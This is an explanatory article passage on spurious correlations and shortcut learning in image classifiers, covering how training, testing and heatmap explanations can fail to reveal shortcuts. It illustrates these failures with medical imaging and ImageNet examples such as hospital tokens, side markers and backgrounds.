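# Spurious correlations in image datasets and why the ones a model has learned are usually unknown

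## How image classifiers are trained, tested and explained

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as a bird species or a diagnosis. Nearly all of them today are neural networks, which learn a rule for assigning labels from a large set of examples that people have already labelled. The rule can be accurate even if it relies on a feature that goes with the label in the collected images but is irrelevant to the task. The association between such a feature and the label is called a spurious correlation, and it becomes a shortcut once a trained model relies on it.

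*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2022) describes an imagined case in which a team wants to train a network to detect cancer in X-ray images from a general hospital and a specialised cancer centre. The centre's images contain many more cancers, and the centre prints a small timestamp in the top-left corner of each one. A network can therefore do well by checking only for the timestamp.

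Suppose a centre and a hospital each supply 1,000 images, and a stamp appears on all of the centre's images and none of the hospital's. If 900 of the centre's images and 100 of the hospital's show cancer, the rule "stamp means cancer" gives the right answer for 1,800 of the 2,000 images, or 90%, without using the tissue.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a pneumonia detector that did surprisingly badly on X-rays from hospitals not included in its training data. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and to combine that with the hospital's pneumonia rate.

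### Training

A neural network contains a large number of adjustable values, its parameters. Given an image, it computes a score for each possible label. A loss function then turns the gap between those scores and the correct label into a single number, which is large when the network is confidently wrong. Training is a search for parameters that make the average loss over the training images as small as possible. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, write it as

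$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, \theta)$$

where each $z_i$ is a training image together with its label, $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $L$ for the loss. The usual name for this procedure is empirical risk minimisation.

The formula contains images, labels and the network's outputs, but no term that separates medical evidence of a tumour from a printed stamp. Any change of parameters that lowers the average loss is an improvement by this measure, whether it strengthens the network's response to abnormal tissue or to the stamp in the corner of the image. Suppose the network can judge tissue correctly three times out of four, equally often for both sources. When the stamp and that judgement disagree, the stamp is then right three times as often, so the most accurate rule available always follows the stamp.

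Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, work through a similar trade-off in a case small enough to solve exactly. A quantity $X_1$ influences an outcome $Y$, with random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ added on the way. A further quantity $X_2$ is simply $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. Here $X_1$ plays the part of a core feature, one that belongs to the task, while $X_2$ merely goes along with the outcome. The prediction of $Y$ with the smallest squared error is

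$$\hat{Y} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2+1}\,X_1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1}\,X_2$$

With $\sigma^2 = 10$, the weights are about 0.09 and 0.91. The weight on $X_2$ grows as the link between the core feature and the outcome gets noisier, even though changing $X_2$ would not affect $Y$.

In the introduction to the same paper, Arjovsky and colleagues write more generally that minimising training error leads machines into "recklessly absorbing all the correlations found in training data". For deep networks, "all" goes further than the evidence. The objective allows a network to use any predictive feature but does not determine which ones it will learn, and according to *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) that remains unclear.

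### Testing

A network with enough parameters can memorise its training images, so developers test it on images it has not seen. They usually split the collection at random before training and hold one part back as a test set. Accuracy on the test set measures how well the learned rule works on new images of the same kind.

The random division also makes the training and test sets alike in every other respect. In the timestamp example, about half of the test images have the stamp, and cancer is as common among them as among the stamped training images. The stamp-reading network therefore scores about 90% on the test set too.

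Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a toy dataset of stars and moons. In the training images, stars appear only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules sort these images correctly: go by shape, count the white pixels (moons are smaller), or go by position. A model using any of these rules would pass a held-out test with the same layout, so the test would not reveal which one it had learned. When Geirhos and colleagues moved the objects to other positions, the accuracy of a simple three-layer network fell to the level of guessing, which showed that it had relied on position. They add that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, could not have taken this shortcut. The rule a network learns therefore depends partly on its design.

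Arjovsky and colleagues object to shuffling data before splitting it into training and test sets. Their example is the NIST collection of handwritten digits, which came from different writers under different conditions. The popular MNIST version mixes the writers evenly between training and test images, which makes the two sets comparable but discards the information about which patterns hold from one writer to the next.

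A distribution shift is a change between the images a model was trained on and those it is later used on. Suppose the stamp-reading cancer detector is used at a third clinic, which prints no stamps and where half of the patients have cancer. It predicts "no cancer" for everyone, so it misses every tumour and its accuracy drops to 50%.

In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) added a spurious correlation to ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They assigned each class one of 22 settings for JPEG compression, a common way to shrink image files. They then varied how often the images in a class used its assigned setting, and trained networks on the results. As the link between class and compression grew stronger, accuracy rose on test images compressed under the same scheme. Accuracy fell on the original test images, though noticeably only once the link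 was fairly strong. A developer who had only the matching test set would have concluded that the network that depended more on compression was the better one.

A shift between training and test data hurts performance only when it changes a feature the model relies on. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a paper on text classifiers, overstates the risk when it calls a collapse in performance inevitable once the two differ. If the third clinic happened to stamp its cancer cases, the network would continue to score well and nobody would learn that it relied on the stamp.

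*Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026), a set of lecture notes written with the help of an AI model, describes a network trained to tell cats from cars, with a small white marker added to the corner of the car pictures. The network scores 98% with the marker and 63% without it. Someone who knows about the marker can remove it and see the gap, but the 98% score alone gives no sign that there is anything in the corner to look for.

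### Explaining

Explanation methods are procedures that report what a trained model's output depends on. The largest family is feature attribution, which gives each pixel or region of an image a score for its importance to the output. Drawn as colours over the image, the scores form a heatmap, also called a saliency map. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey dozens of such methods. Seven of them come up again and again in work on shortcuts:

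- Gradient computes, for each pixel, how strongly the score for a class would respond to a tiny change in that pixel's value.
- SmoothGrad repeats this on many copies of the image with random noise added, and averages the results. The map comes out less speckled.
- Integrated Gradients starts from a reference image, often a black one, and moves in small steps to the real image, adding up the gradients on the way. The pixel scores sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the two images.
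- Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer of the network, which holds a stack of coarse maps of where various patterns occur. It weights each map by the average gradient of the class score, adds the maps up, and enlarges the positive part to the size of the image.
- LIME cuts the image into patches of similar pixels and hides random selections of them. It then fits a simple weighted sum that predicts the model's output from which patches are visible, and the weight of a patch is its importance.
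- SHAP rests on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The features are the players, and each receives the average change in output that it brings when features join in random order. Because the number of combinations is enormous, practical versions approximate this average.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation takes the output score and divides it backwards through the network, layer by layer, among the units that contributed to it. The total stays the same at every layer until it reaches the pixels.

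*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced LIME as a way to explain the predictions of any model. LIME needs only the model's inputs and outputs, whereas gradient-based methods need access to the inside of the network. When LIME is applied to an image, a standard segmentation algorithm divides the image into patches, as *GLIME* (2023) describes.

These methods produce the same form of output but measure different quantities, and even a single method can give different results for the same model and input if the reference input changes. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with a model that multiplies two inputs, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, at the point (1, 1). Integrated Gradients gives each input half of the credit when the reference is (0, 0), but gives the second input all of it when the reference is (1, 0). Both results are correct, because credit is measured relative to the chosen reference.

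Concept methods test whether something a person can name, such as stripes, affects a model's output, whereas feature attribution scores pixels. The best known is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). To find out whether stripes matter for the label "zebra", the user collects a few dozen pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. A simple classifier then finds the direction in one network layer's values that separates the two sets. TCAV reports the fraction of zebra images whose "zebra" score would rise with a small step in that direction. Even random pictures yield some direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and keep only concepts with consistent results. A user could test whether a timestamp matters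 in the same way, but only if they had already thought of timestamps.

Influence methods trace a prediction back to the training images. The direct way to measure a training image's influence is to delete it, retrain the network and see how the loss on the test image changes. Retraining for every image is far too slow, so Koh and Liang estimate the change from gradients and the curvature of the loss around the trained parameters. The method then ranks the training images by their estimated effect on that one prediction. If many of the top-ranked images for a cancer prediction have a stamp on them, a person looking through them may notice it.

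### Looking for artefacts with a heatmap

When developers already suspect an artefact (a trace left by how an image was made, processed or collected), they can test for it without any of these methods. They can measure how the output changes between paired images with and without the timestamp, which is an intervention test. But Zhou and colleagues point out that for almost all datasets, nobody can realistically anticipate every artefact. Developers therefore commonly train the model, draw heatmaps for a number of images, and have a person look for anything that should not matter. Zhou and colleagues describe this practice as widely adopted in medical diagnosis, citing work that includes the detection of breast and pancreatic cancer.

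In the timestamp example, the heatmap would ideally highlight the top-left corner, and someone would notice, crop the corners and retrain the model. If the heatmap highlights the tissue instead, the same person concludes that the model is sound, which is justified only if the method hasn't missed the timestamp.

*Automated interictal epileptic spike detection from simple and noisy annotations* (2025) describes a network that detects the brief spikes epilepsy produces between seizures. It uses brain recordings, which researchers can process much like images. The researchers drew saliency maps for one test patient and found the highest values around signal peaks on neighbouring channels, in line with clinical knowledge. They took this as assurance that the model had learned correct features.

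They had observed plausibility, which is an explanation's agreement with what a person expects, rather than faithfulness, which is its agreement with what the model does. By the standard in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, a faithful explanation identifies every image region that substantially influences the output, and no others. Looking at the map cannot establish faithfulness, because a map that omits the stamp looks the same whether the model ignores the stamp or the method overlooked it.

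The obvious remedy is to compare the heatmap with the features the model really uses. This independent knowledge is the ground truth for an explanation. Zhou and colleagues argue that for a natural dataset, one made of real images used as collected, it does not exist, because the spurious correlations that the methods are meant to find are "by definition, unknown". Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

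1. Real image datasets contain spurious features.
2. Nobody knows which of these features a given trained model relies on.
3. To check an explanation, one has to know which features the model relies on.
4. Therefore nobody can check explanations directly on natural data.

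## What makes a correlation spurious and when it becomes a shortcut

Checking the claim that real image datasets contain spurious features requires a rule for which features count as spurious. Researchers use several such rules, which conflict in some important cases, particularly in medicine. Whether a trained model uses a given feature is a separate question that requires a different kind of evidence.

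### Association and reliance

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, set out this distinction for text classifiers, in notation that applies equally well to images. Let $Y$ be the label and $A$ an attribute of the input, such as whether an X-ray has a timestamp in the corner. Label and attribute are associated in the training data if

$$P(Y=y \mid A=a) \neq P(Y=y)$$

that is, if knowing the attribute changes the probability of the label. In the timestamp example, half of the 2,000 images show cancer, but 90% of the stamped ones do, so the stamp satisfies the formula. Ravuru and Srivastava write $\mathcal{A}_{sub}$ for the attributes that satisfy it for at least one label, and $\mathcal{A}'$ for the attributes that a particular trained model relies on. They take $\mathcal{A}'$ to be a subset of $\mathcal{A}_{sub}$: a model may use some of the associations in its training data and ignore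 others.

Counting is enough to find the associations in a dataset, but finding out which ones a model uses requires testing the model. Ravuru and Srivastava used MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears. To test whether a model uses a pattern like this, they had a language model rewrite examples to remove the pattern while preserving the relation between the sentences. Then they measured how far the classifier's probability for the associated label fell. They tested ten patterns on two networks trained on the same data. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. RoBERTa was unaffected by patterns associated with contradiction that BERT did use. On a sentiment task, the procedure found no reliance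 on any of the associated patterns.

An older name for this kind of reliance in a model is "Clever Hans behaviour", after a horse that had apparently learned to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) equates the term with taking a shortcut and retells the horse's story. Careful examination showed that Hans was reading the faces of the people who asked the questions, and he could not answer when he could not see them. Their expressions had correlated with the right answers all along, but it took hiding the faces to establish that Hans depended on them.

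### Rival definitions of "spurious"

Ravuru and Srivastava call any pair that satisfies their formula a spurious correlation. This definition is too broad because core features also satisfy the formula. In the timestamp example, abnormal-looking tissue is a core feature, and it raises the probability of cancer from 50% to 75%. By this measure, the only difference between the tissue and the timestamp is that the tissue predicts cancer less strongly.

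Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, add a condition. They define a spurious signal as one that encodes the label but has "no meaningful connection" to the process that generates the data for the task. Their example is a hospital tag on an X-ray of a hand, where the task is to estimate the patient's age. But it is hard to say which connections are "meaningful". If one hospital treats mostly children and its staff tag their X-rays, a real chain of events connects the tag to age, though not one that a doctor would accept as evidence of age. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that deciding whether a connection is meaningful ultimately takes domain expertise.

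Arjovsky and colleagues intuitively call a correlation spurious when nobody expects it to hold in the future as it did in the past. They propose a test that seems to need no expert, which is to check whether the correlation varies between sources of data. If cows stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one source and in a different share of the pictures from another, the variation identifies the link between cows and grass as spurious. Their training method, invariant risk minimisation, favours features whose relation to the label is the same in every source. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* points out that this works only if the spurious correlations vary between sources and the task-relevant ones do not.

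A spurious correlation can be stable, and features that belong to the task can change. If every clinic in the training data stamps its cancer cases, the correlation between the stamp and cancer is completely stable. A rotary dial, for example, was once a good sign of a telephone. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give an example of a stable correlation that statisticians would nevertheless call spurious. The phase of the moon drives both the tides and the brightness of the night, so tidal range and brightness are correlated year after year, although neither causes the other. Someone could predict the tides reasonably well by measuring the light.

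Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a mismatch between the solution people intended and the one the network learned. They also describe its symptom, which is good performance on test images that resemble the training images and failure on images that differ systematically. The mismatch and the failure usually occur together. A stamp that every clinic uses is an exception, because nobody intended it as evidence but relying on it never fails.

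Steinmann and colleagues leave the symptom out of their definition. They start from a task and from $F_{\text{relevant}}$, the set of input features relevant to solving it in the intended way. A correlation between the target and any feature outside this set is spurious, however strong it is, and it becomes a shortcut when a model bases its decision on it. Another survey, *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), defines a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label. Steinmann and colleagues object that a spurious correlation can be perfect, as it would be if a stamp appeared on every cancer image and on no other. Taken literally, a non-predictive attribute would have no association with the label. The definition makes sense if it means "not predictive in general", but then it has to specify where the correlation is supposed to hold.

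Bell and Wang examined 287 machine-learning papers to see which standards researchers apply in practice. A paper could apply more than one, or none.

| Standard | Correlations a model should use | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisability | those that hold on unseen data | 126 (44%) |
| Relevance | those relevant to the task | 104 (36%) |
| Harmfulness | those that do no social or ethical harm | 80 (28%) |
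| Human-likeness | those a person would use for the same task | 53 (18%) |
| Causality | those that reflect cause and effect | 12 (4%) |

Researchers often define the term loosely, so the exact counts depend on how Bell and Wang read their papers, but hardly anyone used the usual statistical definition. The standards also conflict. Most nurses are women, so a link between women and the label "nurse" would hold in many new images but could still reinforce a stereotype. The human-likeness standard is a poor fit for medical systems meant to outperform doctors, since no doctor might have noticed a useful pattern in the tissue. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is a relation between the data and the researcher's expectations.

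### Grass, chest drains and tumours

Grass behind an animal is real evidence that the animal is a cow. Suppose an animal is too far away to identify, cow and camel are equally likely, and 80% of cows but only 10% of camels stand on grass. The grass then raises the probability of "cow" from 50% to 89%, so a person would be right to use it. Geirhos and colleagues note that people react faster to objects in their expected surroundings. But when those surroundings are missing, people's judgements suffer much less than those of a network, which may fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

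Arjovsky and colleagues attribute the link between cows and grass to the selection of photographs, while Geirhos and colleagues attribute it to where cows graze. Steinmann and colleagues call a correlation sampling-induced if it comes from the way people collected the data, and world-induced if it already exists outside the dataset. Adebayo and colleagues' definition doesn't help much with world-induced correlations, because the connection between grazing animals and grass is clearly meaningful. The correlation is spurious only because the task is to recognise the animal wherever it stands.

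A chest drain is an even harder case. Doctors insert this tube through the chest wall to let out air after a lung has collapsed, so on an X-ray it is excellent evidence of a collapsed lung. The connection is causal and probably holds in any hospital that treats the condition in the usual way. But a drain marks a disease that doctors have already found and treated. Suppose 80 of the 100 collapsed lungs in an archive have a drain. A network that detects only drains finds those 80 but misses every untreated patient who arrives at the emergency department with a collapsed lung.

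Arjovsky and colleagues' test shows that the drain is spurious if someone thinks to compare treated with untreated patients, and whether there is reason to do so depends on what the tool is for. For a hospital that only wants to count past cases in its archive, the drain would be a good feature. More generally, Bell and Wang note that researchers rarely specify the settings in which a correlation should hold, and that these cannot be all possible settings, because then every correlation would be spurious.

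In cancer pathology, the same problem arises within the tissue. *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (Dawood and colleagues, 2026) examines networks that predict a tumour's molecular features from microscope slides. Such predictions would be faster and cheaper than laboratory tests. The study, published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, covered 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer, according to The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026).

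One of the features was a mutation in the cancer-associated gene BRAF. In colorectal cancer, this mutation often occurs alongside microsatellite instability (MSI), a build-up of errors in short, repeated stretches of DNA. The ASCO Post's *Research Suggests AI Pathology Models May Take Unreliable 'Shortcuts'* reports that the networks used the mutation's relationship with MSI to predict it, instead of identifying a signal specific to BRAF.

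Suppose 200 of 1,000 tumours have MSI, and a BRAF mutation is present in 160 of those and in 40 of the other 800. A rule that predicts the mutation only when a tumour has MSI is right for 920 tumours, or 92%. But it predicts the mutation for all 200 tumours with MSI, so it cannot separate the 160 that have it from the 40 that don't. It also misses all 40 mutated tumours without MSI.

Dawood and colleagues therefore tested the networks within subgroups, such as only tumours with MSI or only high-grade breast cancers. Accuracy fell substantially, according to the University of Warwick's March 2026 statement *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*. The researchers also compared the networks with predictions from tumour grade alone, a pathologist's rating of how abnormal a tumour looks. On certain tasks the networks scored just over 80%, while grade alone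 scored about 75%.

The narrow margin is consistent with the networks largely picking up grade, but two predictors can have similar scores for different reasons. The subgroup results are stronger evidence, but they still fall short of an intervention test because nobody can remove MSI alone from a slide. The signal from a BRAF mutation might also be harder to see in some subgroups.

Unlike a hospital tag, MSI is a property of the tumour, and its correlation with the mutation recurs across patients. According to The Pathologist, the study's standard was an "ideal" model that predicts a biomarker only from that biomarker's own effects on the tissue. This standard reflects the model's intended use in treatment. MSI and the mutation call for different therapies, so a doctor who confused them could choose the wrong one. Relying on MSI might be acceptable for other purposes, such as deciding which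 samples a hospital should test first. The University of Warwick's statement lists triage among the uses where such networks can still be valuable.

### Confounders and suppressors

In the causal sense, a confounder is a variable that influences both a feature and the label and so correlates them. Steinmann and colleagues give bird pictures as an example. A bird's build and abilities influence where it lives and determine whether it is a waterbird or a landbird, so the background and the label are correlated although neither causes the other. Many machine-learning papers use "confounder" for the shortcut feature itself, here the background, but Steinmann and colleagues advise against this.

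A suppressor has no association with the label, yet a model can predict better with it than without it. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, work through a minimal case. The label $y$ is either $+1$ or $-1$. One measurement mixes it with a disturbance $d$ that has nothing to do with the label, and another records only the disturbance:

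$$x_1 = y + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

Knowing only that $x_1 = 2$ doesn't determine $y$, since it could mean $y = 1$ with $d = 1$, or $y = -1$ with $d = 3$. A model that sees only $x_2$ can do no better than guess, but one that sees both $x_1$ and $x_2$ can compute $y = x_1 - x_2$ exactly.

In a photograph, $x_1$ might be the brightness of a mole and $x_2$ the brightness of the skin beside it. The light in the room affects both. The brightness of the surrounding skin is unrelated to whether the mole is dangerous, but a model needs it to correct for the light. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) lists lighting, weather and objects that block the view as possible suppressors in images. It also describes a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure varies with age, a model may need a patient's age to interpret the reading.

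The disturbances in the two measurements need not be identical. Wilming and colleagues derive the best linear rule for the case where they have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and a correlation of $c$. The ratio of the weights is

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

With $s_1 = 2$, $s_2 = 0.5$ and $c = 0.8$, the suppressor's weight is 3.2 times as large as that of the only feature associated with the label. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) therefore warns against reading weights as importance. Even in the simple case, a reader who did so would conclude from the weights $1$ and $-1$ that both measurements contribute equally to the signal.

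Suppressors are an exception to Ravuru and Srivastava's claim that $\mathcal{A}'$ is a subset of $\mathcal{A}_{sub}$. In a similar example, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) lists only feature 1 as related to the target, but both features 1 and 2 as influencing the model. Checking attributes one at a time against the formula would miss $x_2$, because $P(Y \mid x_2) = P(Y)$. It helps prediction only in combination with $x_1$.

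Haufe and colleagues argue that such cases cast doubt on the notion of a model "using" a feature. Editing only the skin beside the mole changes $x_1 - x_2$, so the model relies on that skin, but turning up the light in the room raises both readings by the same amount and leaves the output unchanged. Anyone running an intervention test therefore has to specify whether they are changing pixels or the scene in front of the camera.

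The difference between a suppressor and a shortcut also affects what a developer should do. Cropping the stamps out of the X-rays forces a network to use the tissue, but cropping out the skin around the mole makes the model worse because it leaves only $x_1$. Keeping the skin is also risky, because a flash that lit only the mole would change the mole's reading but not the skin's.

### Why the dataset cannot settle the question

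Steinmann and colleagues point out that the relevant and spurious features in the bird pictures swap roles if the task is to classify the habitat. Suppose every waterbird in a collection is in front of water and every landbird is in front of land. An ornithologist wants a program that recognises the type of bird, and a surveyor wants one that recognises the terrain. Both can train on the same images with the same labels, "water" and "land". The background is spurious for the ornithologist and core for the surveyor, but their data are identical, so no calculation on the dataset alone could determine which feature is spurious for each of them.

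Adding pictures of ducks on lawns would separate the two tasks, but only because the ornithologist would label them "water" and the surveyor "land". The new information comes from what each of them wants. The list of available labels also reflects a choice. Bell and Wang discuss an ImageNet picture of a person holding up a freshly caught fish. Its label is "tench", the species of the fish. ImageNet has no label for "angler" or "person", so the person counts as irrelevant.

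Even methods that seem to avoid this kind of judgement depend on it. Ravuru and Srivastava's procedure needs no human annotation, but they instruct a language model to propose patterns that are "not logically necessary for the classification task". What the language model has learned about the task then determines which associations become candidates. In invariant risk minimisation, the judgement lies in choosing which data sources to compare. In Geirhos and colleagues' pictures of stars and moons, the judgement comes from people, who expect the answer to depend on shape rather than position.

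## How spurious features enter image datasets

Whether a dataset contains spurious features is a factual question once someone has fixed the task and the settings in which a model must work. Researchers have traced many such features to how people took, merged, processed or selected the images. The resulting correlations fall roughly into five groups by origin. In each case, it matters whether the evidence shows only that the correlation exists in the data or also that trained networks rely on it.

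### Where and how people take photographs

Cows tend to appear on grass in image datasets because people photograph animals where they live. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran photographs of cows through a commercial image tagger. For a cow on an alpine pasture, the tagger returned "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, the tagger's top five labels included water and seashore but no animal.

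A few pictures can only illustrate the problem, so Beery and colleagues also ran a large test with camera traps. These cameras stay in one place and fire automatically when they sense heat or motion, so no photographer chooses the scene. Species and background are still correlated, because each location has its own mix of species and a background that hardly changes. If coyotes pass one camera much more often than the others, the rocks in front of that camera predict coyotes.

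Beery and colleagues trained a network on pictures of 15 kinds of animal from 10 locations in the American Southwest. It misclassified 19% of new pictures from the same locations and 41% of pictures from nine other locations. The overall mix of species was similar in both sets, so it probably doesn't explain the gap. The background probably isn't the whole explanation, because cropping the pictures to the animal reduced the error rates to 8% at the same locations and 20% at the new ones, which is still more than twice as high. Lighting and camera type also vary between locations, and cropping doesn't remove them. *WildIng* (2026) still uses these pictures to test wildlife models on unfamiliar regions.

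Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, separated objects from backgrounds in nine broad ImageNet classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle. They deleted the objects and trained networks on the backgrounds that remained. These networks classified about 40–50% of images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. Some of that score came from the deletions, because the size of the missing box is a clue to the class. A network trained only on cut-out objects still scored about 23% on the background images.

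The 40–50% figure shows that backgrounds predict the label, but not that an ordinary network uses them. To test whether networks do, Xiao and colleagues pasted objects onto backgrounds from other pictures, either of the same class or of a random class. Both versions have the same cut-and-paste flaws, so the difference in accuracy between them isolates the effect of the background. The difference was 6–14 percentage points for networks trained on all of ImageNet and 13–22 points for networks trained only on the nine classes. The networks with the highest ImageNet accuracy tended to be better at classifying backgrounds alone, but they lost less accuracy when the background was misleading.

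Photographers also decide where the object goes in the frame. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, found that in most ImageNet classes the object is near the centre of the picture, and that on average it fills about half of the picture. Volleyballs are further from the centre than the objects in any other class. When Fatima and colleagues removed the objects and had software fill the gaps, "volleyball" was among the classes that a network still recognised best. Across all classes, though, small and off-centre objects were only weakly associated with recognition from the background.

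They then pasted objects of different sizes onto either their own background or one from another class. For a standard network, a ResNet-50, with the object in the centre, accuracy was as follows:

| Share of the picture filled by the object | Own background | Random background |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 65.9% | 46.6% |
| 9/64 | 56.5% | 28.4% |
| 1/16 | 38.6% | 8.7% |

Small objects are harder to recognise on any background. The wrong background also removed a larger share of the correct answers when the object was small, 77% for the smallest objects compared with 29% for the largest. Moving the object to a corner made much less difference. Fatima and colleagues pasted whole rectangles, so some of the loss may come from the visible edge between the rectangle and its new surroundings.

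More recent networks still depend on backgrounds. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet pictures, filled the gaps using software under human supervision, and tested six representative networks on the results. On average, the networks named the missing object 13.3% of the time, from 1,000 possible labels. Xiao and colleagues had avoided gap-filling software because it learns correlations of its own and might, for example, fill a gap in a flower with an insect.

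Bersch and colleagues also pasted objects onto backgrounds that varied in how closely they were related to the object. Accuracy fell by 9–19 points between the most and the least related backgrounds, and it declined in all 35 networks they tested, including CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. They measured relatedness by how similarly image classifiers represent two classes. Accuracy followed a different curve when they used distances based on word meanings instead, so the steady decline depends on the classifier-based measure.

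### Merging sources with different rates of the label

Medical datasets often combine images from several institutions. If a disease is more common in one hospital's images than in another's, anything that identifies the hospital also predicts the disease. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues describe the pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals by a metal token. They merged 42,396 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York with 112,120 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The pneumonia label applied to 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but 1.2% of the NIH images.

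Zech and colleagues offer two explanations for this difference. Most of the Mount Sinai images showed inpatients who were too ill to go to the radiology department. The hospital's labels were also more liberal, because the software that extracted them from radiologists' reports counted pneumonia even when a report mentioned it only as possible. Either cause is enough to create the correlation, and a network cannot distinguish between them.

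The study measures performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive image than to a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A rule that ignores the lungs and simply ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image does surprisingly well. In the merged collection, 91.5% of the pneumonia images come from Mount Sinai and 79.9% of the other images come from the NIH, so the rule's AUC is

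$$\text{AUC} = \frac{0.915 + 0.799}{2} \approx 0.857$$

Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two sources, Mount Sinai and the NIH. It reached an AUC of 0.931 on the merged test images, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. Ranking the merged test images only by the pneumonia rate at their source gave an AUC of 0.861. Much of the network's apparent skill therefore came from telling the hospitals apart.

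On X-rays from a third group of hospitals, in Indiana, the same network scored 0.815, no worse than the 0.756 and 0.725 scored by networks trained on one source. Merging sources can add a shortcut and still produce a better model, because the network also trains on more examples of the disease. These comparisons are uncertain, however, because the Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia.

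To isolate the effect of differing pneumonia rates, Zech and colleagues drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH. Pneumonia affected 5% of the patients in every set, but the split of cases between the two sources varied. With equal rates, the AUC was 0.739 on the merged test images and 0.732 on images from Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it rose to 0.899 on the merged images and fell to 0.641 on the Indiana images. With the rates reversed, the AUCs were 0.849 and 0.683. Because the researchers changed only the rates, this is good evidence that unequal rates lead networks to rely on the source.

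Cropping out the metal token would not have hidden which hospital an image came from. A network trained to name the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images, and it could identify an NIH image from most of its regions individually. Even a dataset from one hospital can contain several sources. Mount Sinai's emergency department and inpatient wards used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell their images apart without error. Pneumonia was present in 33% of the emergency images and 41% of the ward images.

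Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers built datasets in which the positive and negative images came from entirely different sources. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) recreated this design in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, taking 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients from a repository of journal figures and web images, and all their negative images from the NIH. Every systematic difference between the two sources therefore predicted the label.

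The resulting networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then tested the effect of the markers that label the left or right side of the body by swapping them between a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of nearly 280 for the positive image and rose about a million-fold for the negative one. Swapping random patches of the same size typically had much less effect.

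Using more similar sources didn't solve the problem. DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks on positive and negative images that both came from the Valencia region, and these networks still did much worse on images from elsewhere. The positive and negative images came from separate collections, which covered different periods and different numbers of hospitals. Some differences between positive and negative images, such as how patients stood in front of the scanner, also appeared in more than one dataset, so some of the accuracy the networks kept on images from other hospitals may also have come from shortcuts.

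Curation can help keep particular spurious features out of a dataset. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each check a dataset for one kind of shortcut. Image sharpness and contrast separated positive from negative cases in COVIDx, which computer scientists had assembled, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three collections may still contain other shortcuts, such as how patients were standing, which a check for sharpness would not detect.

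### The process of care

Patients often have X-rays after their treatment has begun, so the images show signs of treatment as well as disease, but the label usually names only the disease. Chest drains, for example, are used to treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, so their presence in an image predicts that label. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, measured this correlation in the NIH's public collection of chest X-rays.

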